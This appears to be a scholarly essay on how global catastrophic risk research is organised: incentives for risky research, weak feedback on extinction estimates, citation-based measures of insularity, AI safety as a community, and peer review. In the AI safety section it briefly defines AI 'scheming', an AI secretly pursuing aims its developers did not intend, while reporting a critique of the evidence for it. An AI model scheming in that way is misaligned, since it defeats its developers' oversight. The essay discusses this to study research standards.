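*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) presents a computer model of this kind of search, in which a research topic is a landscape. Each point is an approach to the topic, such as a particular type of experiment, and its height is the importance of what a scientist would find there. Simulated scientists start at random points and move around looking for peaks. Some ignore what others have found, "followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid them.

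Weisberg and Muldoon report that, in their model, communities of followers did worse than communities of loners, while mavericks did far better. In mixed communities, the mavericks also made the followers more productive. Currie notes that most such models let scientists move only to neighbouring points on the landscape, so these mavericks can't leap across it. They still cover more of it as a group, which is the kind of creativity he thinks matters for science.

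Other philosophers have shown that the result depends heavily on the details of the model. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced it in another programming language, but found that small changes to the rules that individual scientists follow affect it. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search, and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue that deliberately seeking new approaches is not necessarily the best strategy. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the finding that everyone should be a maverick to implausible modelling choices. In her own model, dividing the work between explorers and people who follow up their finds helps under certain conditions. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that a variety of search methods helps only when the problem is hard enough. This favours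 Currie's view, since few problems are harder than global catastrophic risk.

Wide searches help in these models because a simulated scientist who reaches a new point learns how high it is, and others can then follow. A bigger obstacle to applying the models to existential risk is that someone who proposes a new route to human extinction usually has no comparable way to find out whether the idea is any good.

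### Whether scientific careers discourage risk

Currie takes much of his case about incentives from the philosopher Kyle Stanford. Scientists' careers have depended on their peers' approval since the nineteenth century, and after the Second World War scientists also had to compete for grants judged by their peers. Many laboratories are now so large that a leader who pursues an odd idea also risks the careers of junior staff. Currie adds that leading journals favour their discipline's core topics and that jobs are scarce. According to a *Nature* editorial he cites, only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post. He also uses Huw Price's term "reputation trap" for subjects so disreputable that even open-minded interest can damage a scientist's reputation.

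In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan measured how novel papers fare. They took research articles from 2001 in the Web of Science, a large citation database, and counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1% in the long run, but their success varied more. They also appeared in less prestigious journals and were less likely to be among the most cited in their first few years.

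Scientists reward novelty, but often too late for someone on a three-year contract. But this measure of novelty suits GCR research badly, because a paper that cites a volcanology journal next to an ethics journal may look novel even if its argument is old. Citations also show that other people found a paper useful, not that it was right.

Caution can also spread without anyone choosing it. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated 100 laboratories, each either conservative or risk-taking. A conservative laboratory succeeds 80% of the time and earns one unit of credit per success. Risk-taking laboratories succeed much less often, and some never do, but each success earns more. Each round, an old laboratory closes, and a student from a laboratory with a lot of credit opens a new laboratory of the same type.

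This process can favour risk-takers even when taking risks lowers a laboratory's expected earnings. In one version, where a risky success earned 10 units, the average risk-taking laboratory could initially expect 0.5 units per round and the average conservative one 0.8, yet the two types prevailed equally often. A few very successful risk-takers earned more than anyone else, and their students founded the new laboratories. Tougher competition helped risk-takers even more, contrary to Stanford's suggestion that competition makes scientists more cautious.

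The result changes if success is hard to pass on. A student of an economist who models household bargaining can build another such model, but a student of Einstein could not count on matching his discoveries. When O'Connor gave each new risk-taking laboratory a chance of success unrelated to its parent's, conservative laboratories tended to win. She offers the model only as an account of how caution could spread, and she measures success in credit, which may not match scientific value.

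Some successes in GCR research can be taught to others, but not all. A student at ALLFED can learn to adapt a model of how food could be produced after a loss of sunlight, but nobody can teach a student to come up with the field's next founding idea. By O'Connor's reasoning, adventurous research is more likely to last if other people can learn its methods.

In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) argue that scientists are cautious because, when a project fails, distant colleagues can't easily tell whether the researcher took a brave risk or did very little work. A community that wants its members to work hard therefore has to reward publishable results more than failures, which makes risky projects less attractive.

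In their numerical example, a researcher chooses a level of effort, e, and a level of risk, r, both between 0 and 1. The chance of a publishable result is e(1 − r), and the average value of publishable results is r, so:

expected scientific value = e × r × (1 − r)

The expected value is highest, at 0.25, when effort is 1 and risk is one half. But rewards steep enough to bring this about would leave many hard-working researchers with little reward. Researchers who set their own rewards would rather share them more evenly. They then work less and take less risk, and the expected value falls by almost a fifth, to about 0.20. If colleagues could see effort and risk directly, they could reward everyone who did the agreed work equally and still get the full 0.25.

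Gross and Bergstrom assume that all researchers are alike and attempt only one project each. Their proof that risk-taking falls covers only the case where effort affects only the chance of publication, although they expect it to fall in most realistic cases.

The models and data support a weaker claim than Currie's. Individual scientists often have reason to choose safe research, but the effect on a whole science depends on how much credit a rare success brings and whether successful scientists can train successors. The evidence also concerns ordinary academic science, while many GCR researchers work at non-profits or publish on forums, where the safe choice may be to agree with a donor or a senior colleague.

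### The case for stricter checks

Even if scientists have too few reasons to search widely, more wide-ranging ("hot") searches might not improve their research. In *Creativity in the social epistemology of science* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2020), Schneider questions whether Currie's account of creativity applies as he intends. Schneider draws on remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli and concludes that the relationship between creativity, conservatism and the health of a science is still poorly understood.

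Rovelli complained in 2018 that theoretical physicists were too ready to pursue any speculation that nobody had refuted. He argued that the great advances came from people who worked closely with existing theories and data. If he is right, a community can make wide leaps for decades, achieve little, and still count as creative by Currie's definition. Currie partly concedes this, accepting that his definition doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one and that it leaves out the trained judgement some people use to recognise which strange ideas are worth trying.

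Researchers who estimate the chance of extinction get almost no feedback on their accuracy. Suppose one team puts the yearly probability of some catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of fifty years without the catastrophe is 99.5% on the higher estimate and 99.95% on the lower one, so fifty such years would hardly help anyone choose between the estimates. If a weather forecaster were wrong by a factor of ten, the error would usually become clear within months.

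The lack of regular feedback on unprecedented risks is an argument for stricter standards. Journal editors can take more chances with weak papers when later results will expose many of the errors. Without those results, a weak estimate can circulate for decades.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) found signs that this was happening in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They collected 67 claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard and rated the methods behind them, along with some methods not yet applied to existential risk. The ratings are their own informal judgements, and the table gives six of them. "Ease of use" means how easily a small research group could apply the method.

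| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Simple models based on past events | Low | Low | High |
| Averaged survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian networks (models of linked causes) | Medium to high | High | Low |
| Adapted large scientific models | High | High | Very low |

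The methods that are easiest for small groups to use have the lowest ratings for rigour. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

Beard and colleagues found that people in existential risk studies often kept citing poor estimates when sounder ones existed. For example, they widely cite a 1990 estimate of how often super-eruptions occur that is higher than most others and that volcanologists often consider pessimistic. A calculation also isn't always more reliable than an opinion. Two groups of scientists used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

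Many researchers also failed to explain their reasoning or say how uncertain they were, even when this would have taken little extra effort. Beard and colleagues attribute this to concerns about reputation, since admitting uncertainty may make a researcher seem less credible and setting out every step gives critics something to attack. This supports Currie's idea that incentives should fit the subject, but it suggests different incentives from those he emphasises. If undetected error is one of the main difficulties, the field should reward checking at least as much as originality.

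Methods for estimating these risks have improved somewhat since 2020. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and forecasters with good track records spent months estimating and debating the risks. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median forecaster at 1%. The tournament was a clear advance on a quick conference survey, but nobody will soon learn which group's estimate was more accurate.

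A field that published only well-tested estimates would have almost nothing to publish about technologies that don't exist yet. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote, wanted "higher standards of evidence" for apocalyptic predictions because so much is at stake. But high stakes can also justify acting on weak evidence, as people do when they insure a house against fire.

### Searching widely and checking strictly

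Wide searches and strict checks conflict less than they seem to, because Currie is mainly concerned with which answers researchers try, while Beard and colleagues focus on the ones that get repeated. Researchers can explore almost any scenario and still refuse to repeat a probability given without stated reasoning.

Currie uses dinosaur research as an example of a science becoming hotter. For over a century, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into bird-hipped and lizard-hipped groups. In 2017, Matthew Baron and colleagues reanalysed a wide range of anatomical features and drew a different family tree. Critics reworked the analysis and recovered the old tree, but Baron's team replied that the support for it was too weak to rule out the new one. The case also shows that it is useful to publish an analysis that opponents can rework.

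Existential risk researchers have no past human extinctions to study, but they can make parts of their claims easier to check. A fault tree, for example, breaks a disaster such as an accidental nuclear war into the failures needed to cause it. Critics can then dispute each step separately, and false alarms can provide evidence about some of them. Students can also learn the method, which matters if O'Connor is right about how risky research spreads.

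Careful questioning can help experts think about unfamiliar dangers without lowering the standard of argument. In an unpublished study that Beard and colleagues describe, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They tended to dispute that this could happen. Manheim then asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, and that expert now argued that public health measures would always be enough. The specialists refused to let him quote them because they feared for their reputations, much as Currie would predict.

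Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and anyone with an extreme answer has to justify it. Its emphasis on consensus may push experts to conform. The IDEA protocol is a newer method that existential risk researchers helped to develop. It may suit hot searches better, because experts argue directly and don't have to agree at the end. Beard and colleagues also praise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for stating likelihood and confidence separately. A GCR researcher who did the same could report a striking probability and admit little confidence in it.

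Researchers need to be able to make a living from this work. Journals could follow *PLOS ONE*, which accepts any result its reviewers consider methodologically sound. Some journals also offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers approve a study's design before the results exist. Gross and Bergstrom think this format protects researchers from the risk of a null result but may work against ideas that reviewers find implausible. They also think it suits surveys better than theory. An institute that can see how hard its staff work could keep paying them when projects fail, and treat a careful correction of another researcher's estimate as an achievement. Structured questioning of experts takes time and skills that small groups often lack, so funders who want better estimates will probably have to pay for them specifically.

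## How to tell an insular community from an ordinary specialism

How well research is checked depends partly on who checks it, because colleagues who share an assumption rarely notice it. Members of every specialism mostly read, cite and trust one another. Researchers who study colour vision in mantis shrimps, for example, mostly cite each other, because hardly anyone else has measured it. Critics often call the GCR field insular, meaning that its members do the same.

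A charge of insularity therefore needs a baseline, which is how much a community's subject would lead it to rely on its own members' work and judgement. The community is insular if it relies on them more than that. The shrimp researchers are insular only if they neglect something relevant, such as a better model of colour vision developed for butterflies.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

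A community can neglect outside work because its members have never come across it or don't trust the people who produced it. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher Nguyen (2018) argues that people often confuse the two. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. The friends keep this person up to date on opera and ballet but may never mention that the country is sliding into fascism.

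An echo chamber is a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders. To belong, people have to accept certain core beliefs, including reasons to distrust everyone else. Nguyen builds on research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella into conservative American broadcasters, who taught their audiences to discount other news media.

Showing the members of a bubble what they have missed easily bursts it, but doing the same in an echo chamber can backfire. Suppose a senior GCR researcher tells students that economists will always dismiss extinction risk because they can't think clearly about rare events. When an economist later raises a sound objection, it matches what the students were told to expect, so they trust the senior researcher more. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this "evidential preemption". Nguyen thinks the way out is for an outsider to win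 a member's trust, which takes much longer than presenting evidence.

Distrust is sometimes justified. As Nguyen points out, an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany had good reason to distrust most of the people around them. Scientists also have to ignore much of what outsiders send them, or they would never finish their own work. Distrust becomes a problem when people discount a claim because an outsider made it, regardless of how reliable that outsider has been.

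Citation counts can therefore reveal a bubble but not an echo chamber. Nguyen makes a similar point about studies of news reading. Liberals and conservatives visit many of the same websites, but this shows only that each side sees the other's news, not that it believes any of it, so it does not support some researchers' claim that political echo chambers don't exist. A research community could cite its critics in every paper and still be an echo chamber if it cited them only to dismiss them. To find out, someone would have to read the sentences around the citations and check whether outside criticism ever changed what members later wrote.

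Agreement inside a community is also weaker evidence than it looks. In one of Nguyen's examples, a man who believes in the Paleo diet gathers friends who believe in it too, and takes their agreement as a sign that he is right. If an institute mainly hires people who already consider AI the greatest risk, a survey of its staff is poor evidence for that view. Such agreement can still be some evidence if people had good reasons for choosing whom to trust, as when a climate scientist relies on colleagues who have analysed data that she hasn't.

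*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview project, tried to collect independent opinions by asking participants to answer from their own model of the world and not defer to others. This is a sensible instruction, but people who have read the same work for ten years can't set aside its influence when asked.

Nguyen also uses the term "cognitive island" for a subject in which no empirical test can show whether a supposed expert really is one. He suggests morality and art as possible examples. Well-meaning people can create their own echo chamber in such a subject, because they can only choose experts whose judgements resemble theirs. Estimating the chance of human extinction this century comes close to being a cognitive island, but researchers can test their estimates of how well potatoes grow in dim light.

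The evidence on the GCR field points more clearly to bubbles than to echo chambers. For example, people in existential risk studies keep citing the 1990 super-eruption estimate that Beard, Rowe and Fox criticised, but nothing suggests that they distrust volcanologists. They may not have read the later papers, in which case an email from a volcanologist could solve the problem.

### Measuring citations against a baseline

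Social network researchers have a simple measure of how far a group keeps to itself. David Krackhardt and Robert Stern proposed the E-I index in 1988 to study friendships within organisations, and it can also be applied to citations:

E-I index = (external − internal) / (external + internal)

The index is −1 if all of a group's links stay inside the group and +1 if they all go outside.

Suppose a group writes 5% of the relevant papers on a subject and gives 60 of every 100 citations to its own work. Its index is (40 − 60) / 100, or −0.2. If it cited in proportion to the available papers, it would give 5 citations to its own work and 95 to other people's, for an index of 0.9. The group's score looks only slightly inward on its own, but very inward compared with 0.9.

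The comparison depends on which papers count as relevant. In the table, the group's citations stay the same and only its share of the relevant papers changes.

| Group's share of relevant papers | Index if it cited in proportion | Actual index | Chance of citing a given inside paper, compared with an outside one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | −0.2 | 28.5 times as high |
| 30% | 0.4 | −0.2 | 3.5 times as high |
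| 60% | −0.2 | −0.2 | The same |

The group's members will probably define the subject more narrowly than their critics will, which raises the group's share of the relevant papers. A group that models food supply after a volcanic eruption might write most of the papers on that exact topic but very few on crop failure. The list of relevant papers would be fairest if people outside the group drew it up before anyone counted the citations.

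Everett and Borgatti (2012), in *Categorical attribute based centrality*, show how unequal group sizes can make the index misleading. In one of their examples, 10 of 50 possible links within groups exist, and 5 of 25 possible links between groups. People have formed 20% of the possible links in both cases, so they have no preference for insiders. But because there are more insiders to choose from, the index is −0.33, which looks like a clear preference for them.

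Everett and Borgatti suggest dividing each count by its largest possible value before calculating the index. For the invented group that writes 5% of the papers, a similar correction divides 60 by 5 and 40 by 95, which gives an index of −0.93, compared with 0 for a group that cites in proportion. The uncorrected index is still useful for estimating what newcomers will read. Insiders' work will make up 60% of the reading of a student who joins the group, whatever the reason, and the student will probably pick up the group's habits of thought.

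Statistical tests still need a baseline. Niezink (2025), in *The E-I index uncovered*, warns that researchers often misinterpret significance tests of the index and stresses choosing the right reference value. Random citation is usually the wrong baseline for a science, because researchers don't cite at random and nearly every specialism would fail the test. A better comparison is another specialism of similar size, age and breadth. If researchers who study earthquakes in one region are 25 times as likely to cite one another as to cite other relevant work, a figure of 28.5 for a GCR group would be unremarkable.

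### What the 2025 review found

Jehn and colleagues carried out the first systematic bibliometric study of the GCR literature, using publication records as their data. In July 2024, they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for the field's two main terms and found 3,437 documents. They then linked the documents by bibliographic coupling, which measures how similar two documents are by how many references they share.

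A shared reference counted for less if many documents in the collection cited it. If 200 documents cited Bostrom's 2002 paper, for instance, it would add only 1/200 to the link between any two of them, while a report cited by just two documents would add 1/2. Without this adjustment, a few famous works would make documents across the field look alike.

Software then sorted the linked documents into clusters. The team discarded documents that shared no references with the main group, very weakly linked documents, and clusters of five or fewer documents. Each of the nine authors read titles and abstracts and described the clusters independently before the team agreed on names. They also removed clusters on unrelated subjects, such as papers that use "existential risk" to mean the danger an illness poses to one person.

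This left 1,105 documents, about a third of the original number, in ten clusters. One, which Jehn and colleagues call foundations, holds the field's key early texts. Four cover particular dangers or technologies: AI, climate change, pandemics and new biotechnologies. The other five cover governance, transhumanism, food security, how people reason about risk, and how to manage it.

The literature broadened as its yearly output grew roughly fifteenfold between 2010 and 2023. Until 2010, most publications were about foundations or governance. Research on food security began to form a cluster around 2015. In 2020, output fell in most clusters but rose in the pandemic cluster, probably because Covid-19 drew researchers away from other topics. About a quarter of each year's publications now focus on AI, and slightly fewer focus on climate change.

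Jehn and colleagues found that a small group of authors publishes most of the documents in the foundations and food security clusters, but did not find this in the other clusters. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most overall, and Baum is the dominant author on foundations. The United States and the United Kingdom account for most publications. Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute substantially, and very few authors work outside the richer countries of the OECD.

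About 75% of the authors are men, according to software that guesses gender from first names. The figure is about 85% in food security, and only pandemics and biotechnology come close to an even balance. All ten of the most prolific authors are men.

This concentration can produce inward citation without insularity. If ten people have written most of the papers on emergency foods, they will cite one another even if they have read everything else on the subject. But the concentration also leaves few other people to notice a mistake that all ten make.

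All the clusters share at least some references. The largest overlaps are between foundations and climate change and between foundations and AI. Among the smaller clusters, food security also overlaps heavily with foundations, while the others overlap most with clusters other than foundations. Climate change is the most evenly connected cluster, and the review describes it as linking GCR ideas to wider research on risk.

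Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, though a few documents on it share references with the rest of the collection. The review also found little on asteroids or ecosystem collapse, although scientists have studied both for decades. Jehn and colleagues suggest that research on nuclear war and ecosystems has large communities that are older than the term "global catastrophic risk" and had no need to adopt it.

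### What the review's design cannot show

Judging whether the GCR field is insular requires knowing which outside papers are relevant and how often GCR researchers cite them. Jehn and colleagues set out to map the literature that uses the field's own terms, so their study does not provide either piece of information.

Jehn and colleagues searched for documents by vocabulary, which leaves out many of the outsiders whose work would form the baseline. Researchers at the University of Helsinki, for example, study shocks to the world's food supply that are large enough to matter for GCR. Jehn and colleagues consider this work quite similar to some research in their food cluster, but the Helsinki researchers don't describe it in GCR terms. The search can also miss insiders. It missed a study Jehn himself led on how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, because the study uses neither search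 phrase.

The search also returned papers by people who have nothing to do with the field, including the pandemic papers that use "existential risk" loosely and some unrelated documents in the transhumanism cluster. Calculating an E-I index for all 1,105 documents would mean counting these people as members of the community.

Dropping the documents that shared no references, roughly half of the collection, probably made the remaining literature look more connected than it is. The dropped documents included several critiques of the field, among them Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk*. They also included *The Era of Global Risk*, an introduction to the field from the Cambridge centre, so the exclusions don't show that critics and insiders read different things. Gaps in the database may explain some of these cases. Jehn and colleagues looked through the excluded documents by hand and discussed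 the relevant ones, but did not add them back to the network.

The review also missed most forum writing, and this gap matters most for AI. It cites a 2022 study in which Jan Kirchner and colleagues gathered AI alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) from many sources and found only a small fraction of it in traditional academic outlets. Forum writers probably link to one another more than journal authors do, so leaving them out may make the field look less insular than it is. Nobody has measured this for the GCR field as a whole.

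The largest limitation is that bibliographic coupling measures shared references, not who cites whom. A hundred GCR papers that cited only the same fifty papers by climate scientists would be very closely coupled without citing any insiders. If a hundred papers each cited a different set of insiders, they would be weakly coupled but completely inward-looking. Many documents outside the foundations cluster also seem to cite the founding texts mainly for a definition. A paper that takes its definition from Bostrom and everything else from volcanologists hardly depends on the GCR field's judgement.

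An anonymous referee for the journal thought the methods sound but expected that repeating the work would not produce exactly the same results, because so much depended on the judgement of the people sorting the documents. A second referee objected to the draft's claim that the field's focus on AI came from its origins, pointing out that Bostrom's 2002 paper has only one paragraph on AI. In the published version, Jehn and colleagues accept this but note that much of the early research under the field's own name paid a lot of attention to AI, and that the focus has since grown. The correction was useful, but the second referee also mentioned having once considered writing such a review, so it may have come from somebody close to the field.

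Five of the nine authors listed addresses at ALLFED or the Cambridge centre, two of the four organisations they name as the main homes of prolific authors. Insiders have the knowledge to sort the literature, but they also have reasons to see it favourably. Their conclusion that the field is "partially isolated" is more credible because it doesn't flatter them.

A direct test would not be very hard. Someone could ask food scientists with no ties to the GCR field to list the most important papers on global food shocks, then count how many the food security cluster's authors cite. They could do the same for a food science specialism of similar size. The result would apply only to food research, which is an advantage because some parts of the GCR field are probably inward-looking and others are not.

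### Studies of AI safety as a community

AI safety, which in this literature mainly means research on preventing advanced AI from causing catastrophes, now makes up a good part of the GCR field. It has also attracted more study as a community than the rest of the field has.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study this community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of making knowledge, including what it accepts as evidence. They trace how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and examine how these ideas develop and spread through career advice, web forums, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

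A newcomer to AI safety could in principle get career advice, reading, an audience and a prize from the same network of people. That creates good conditions for a bubble, but physics students also get their training, reading and prizes from physicists. AI safety would differ from an ordinary specialism if it depended on insiders more than its subject requires. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe this community in depth rather than compare it with others, so their study can't show whether AI safety does.

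Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community in which friends, partners and colleagues often work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in machine learning venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, complained that newcomers from AI safety sometimes reinvented existing methods. Both are signs of a bubble, because people overlooked outside work without necessarily distrusting it.

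The article relies on interviews and anecdotes, and the publication's main funder also pays for much of the work the article criticises. The article also shows that the separation has causes on both sides. Krueger recalled that until recently most academics dismissed the community as "very fringe", and another researcher compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about religious recruiters. A low rate of collaboration with outsiders may therefore mean that outsiders refused to collaborate.

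Christopher Summerfield and colleagues raised a more serious concern in 2025, in a paper on AI "scheming" that Transformer quotes at length. Scheming means that an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. They compared research on scheming to studies of ape language fifty years ago, in which researchers who badly wanted to find language often read too much into the animals' signs. They wrote that most papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. Summerfield and colleagues took the risk seriously and asked for better evidence. Sceptics can over-interpret results too, so the remedy is to involve people with different expectations rather than replace one group with the other.

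Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They describe safety researchers as concentrating on controlling powerful systems, and ethics researchers as concentrating on present harms such as biased decisions. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

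This corresponds to an E-I index of about −0.66. If two groups of equal size mixed at random, half the links would be internal and the index would be 0. Roytburg and Miller used two better baselines. They shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors, and separately rewired the network at random while keeping each author's number of links. The real network was significantly more divided than the random versions.

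This result is weaker because Roytburg and Miller classify authors by the keywords in their own papers, so each joint paper makes its authors look more alike. For example, an author who has written only about safety can't have a co-author who has written only about ethics, because their joint paper would count towards both records. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. It would be better to classify each pair of co-authors by the papers they wrote without each other. Also, 51% of the authors with two or more papers had a mixed record, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate communities.

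Contact between the two sides seems to depend on a small number of well-connected people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, out of 4,564, the share of collaborations within each side rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. They also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides. If a few of these people changed jobs, much of the contact could be lost.

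The study measures how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, not from science in general. Roytburg and Miller left out nearly 96,000 papers on other AI topics, so their results would not show whether a safety researcher often works with mainstream machine learning researchers. They also left out preprints and forums, where the most self-contained AI safety work appears. People who never write papers together may still read each other's work.

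The result also depends on where the community's border lies, and a community can look less insular just by defining itself more broadly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition under which AI safety includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations often think and talk about the field. Under the simple definition, most AI ethics research would be AI safety research, and links between the two would count as internal.

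### When separation helps

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman showed that a group of scientists can be more likely to find the truth if each sees fewer of the others' results.

In his model, scientists choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. In each round, they use whichever method they think is better and share the results with their neighbours in a network. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Using the old method produces no evidence about the new one. If all the scientists come to believe that the new method is worse, nobody tests it again, so the community never finds out if that belief is wrong.

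An invented example shows how this happens. Six scientists know that an old method works half the time and that a new one works either 60% or 40% of the time, but they don't know which. The true figure is 60%. All six start 60% confident that the new method is better, and each tries it ten times. Five of them get 5 successes, which fits both possibilities equally well, but the sixth is unlucky and gets only 2. If everyone sees every result, all six drop to about 12% confidence and permanently give up the better method.

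Now suppose the six sit in a circle and each sees only their own results and their two neighbours'. The unlucky scientist and both neighbours give up, but the other three haven't seen the bad results and keep testing. If those three get six successes in every ten tries, the two neighbours are back at 60% confidence after three rounds and start testing again. The unlucky scientist can then learn from them.

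Zollman found that sparsely connected groups were more reliable but took longer to settle, because sound results, like misleading ones, spread slowly through them. In a later paper he used stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954 the American doctor E. D. Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. Fewer researchers might have abandoned the idea if Palmer's result had spread less widely.

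Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that limiting communication between scientists helps only under some conditions. The benefit is largest when the problem is hard, for example because the methods differ little, the group is small or each scientist collects little data. On easier problems, well-connected groups did about as well as less connected ones and finished sooner. The model is relevant to GCR because many of the field's questions are hard in this sense. However, researchers in the model always get some feedback when they test a method, while people who estimate the chance of human extinction do not. Keeping them apart therefore preserves their different opinions without helping anyone find out who is right.

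Separation may well have helped early AI safety research. When most academics dismissed the subject, a community with its own forums and funders could keep working on it, and the subject is now popular with computer science students. This is only a partial defence of separation, which has also kept parapsychology going for most of a century. The difference is whether outsiders eventually get to test the results.

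Separation can also help inside the field. Two teams that model harvests after a nuclear war could build their models without sharing code, then compare the results. If they shared code, one programming error could affect both models, and their agreement would mean little.

Zollman's model supports an insular community less than it first appears to, because it favours almost the opposite arrangement, in which several groups work somewhat apart and each keeps some contact with outsiders. Members of an insular community usually have very close contact with one another and little with outsiders. If they all read the same forum, one persuasive post can change most of their minds within days, and contrary results from elsewhere may arrive late or not at all. The community then has both the weakness of the fully connected group and the slow spread of news found in the circle.

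Separation does the most harm when people also distrust one another. In 2018, O'Connor and James Weatherall changed the model so that scientists gave less weight to evidence from people whose beliefs differed from their own. The community often split into lasting camps, and one camp kept rejecting the better method even though its members could see all the evidence for it. The disagreement in Zollman's circle was useful because it lasted long enough for more evidence to arrive and ended once everyone accepted that evidence.

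## Peer review and the choice of where to publish

In peer review, independent experts assess a piece of research, usually before a journal accepts it but sometimes after it is public. In most sciences, this is the only time that someone with no obligation to the author has to read the work closely.

Peer review has four functions. Referees look for errors, help editors select papers, and give comments that help authors improve the text. Their approval also certifies the work to people who can't judge it themselves, such as civil servants. A journal can perform one of these functions well and another badly.

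### How well peer review works

Two experiments at the *British Medical Journal* tested how well referees find errors. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper, and 221 referees found an average of two each. Ten years later, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent about 600 referees papers that each contained nine major errors. The referees found fewer than three on average in the first paper, and training them helped only a little.

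A single referee therefore misses most errors, but several can do much better if they notice different things. If three referees each have an independent 30% chance of finding a given error, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Specialists also help. In 2016, Rachel Bruce and colleagues reviewed 22 randomised trials of ways to improve peer review at medical journals. Training referees made no clear difference, but adding a statistician improved the final papers. A GCR paper built on a crop model would probably gain more from one referee who runs crop models than from a third expert on existential risk.

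NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, measured how consistently referees select papers. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers had two separate committees both judge about a tenth of the submissions. The third row of the table is calculated from the acceptance rates.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
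| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 39% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the selection. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared the referees' scores with how often other researchers cited the papers. The scores predicted citations for the rejected papers but not for the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. A GCR journal could therefore probably keep out weak work, but one rejection would be weak evidence about how good a competent paper is.

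Authors' names also influence referees. In a 2022 experiment, Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent the same finance paper to several hundred referees. When the only name on it was a little-known researcher's, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when it had no name and 23% when the only name was a Nobel laureate's.

Peer review seems to improve papers slightly. In 1994, Steven Goodman and colleagues compared 111 medical manuscripts before and after review and editing, and found improvements on 33 of 34 measures of quality. In 2020, Clarissa Carneiro and colleagues compared biology journal articles with preprints, which are papers posted online before any journal has reviewed them. The articles reported about five percentage points more of the information readers need to judge a study.

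Certification is harder to test because it depends on what outsiders believe. In 2007 Tom Jefferson and colleagues reviewed the research for Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, and found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research. Few studies had tested this directly, so the finding doesn't show that peer review fails.

Outsiders rely on the label anyway. In 2023, for example, the biology journal *eLife* stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review. It now publishes them with the referees' reports and a short assessment of how important and convincing the work is. Readers learn more from these than from a simple acceptance. But the next year Clarivate, the company that calculates journal impact factors, no longer indexed *eLife* in full, and the journal lost its impact factor, a measure many universities use to judge researchers.

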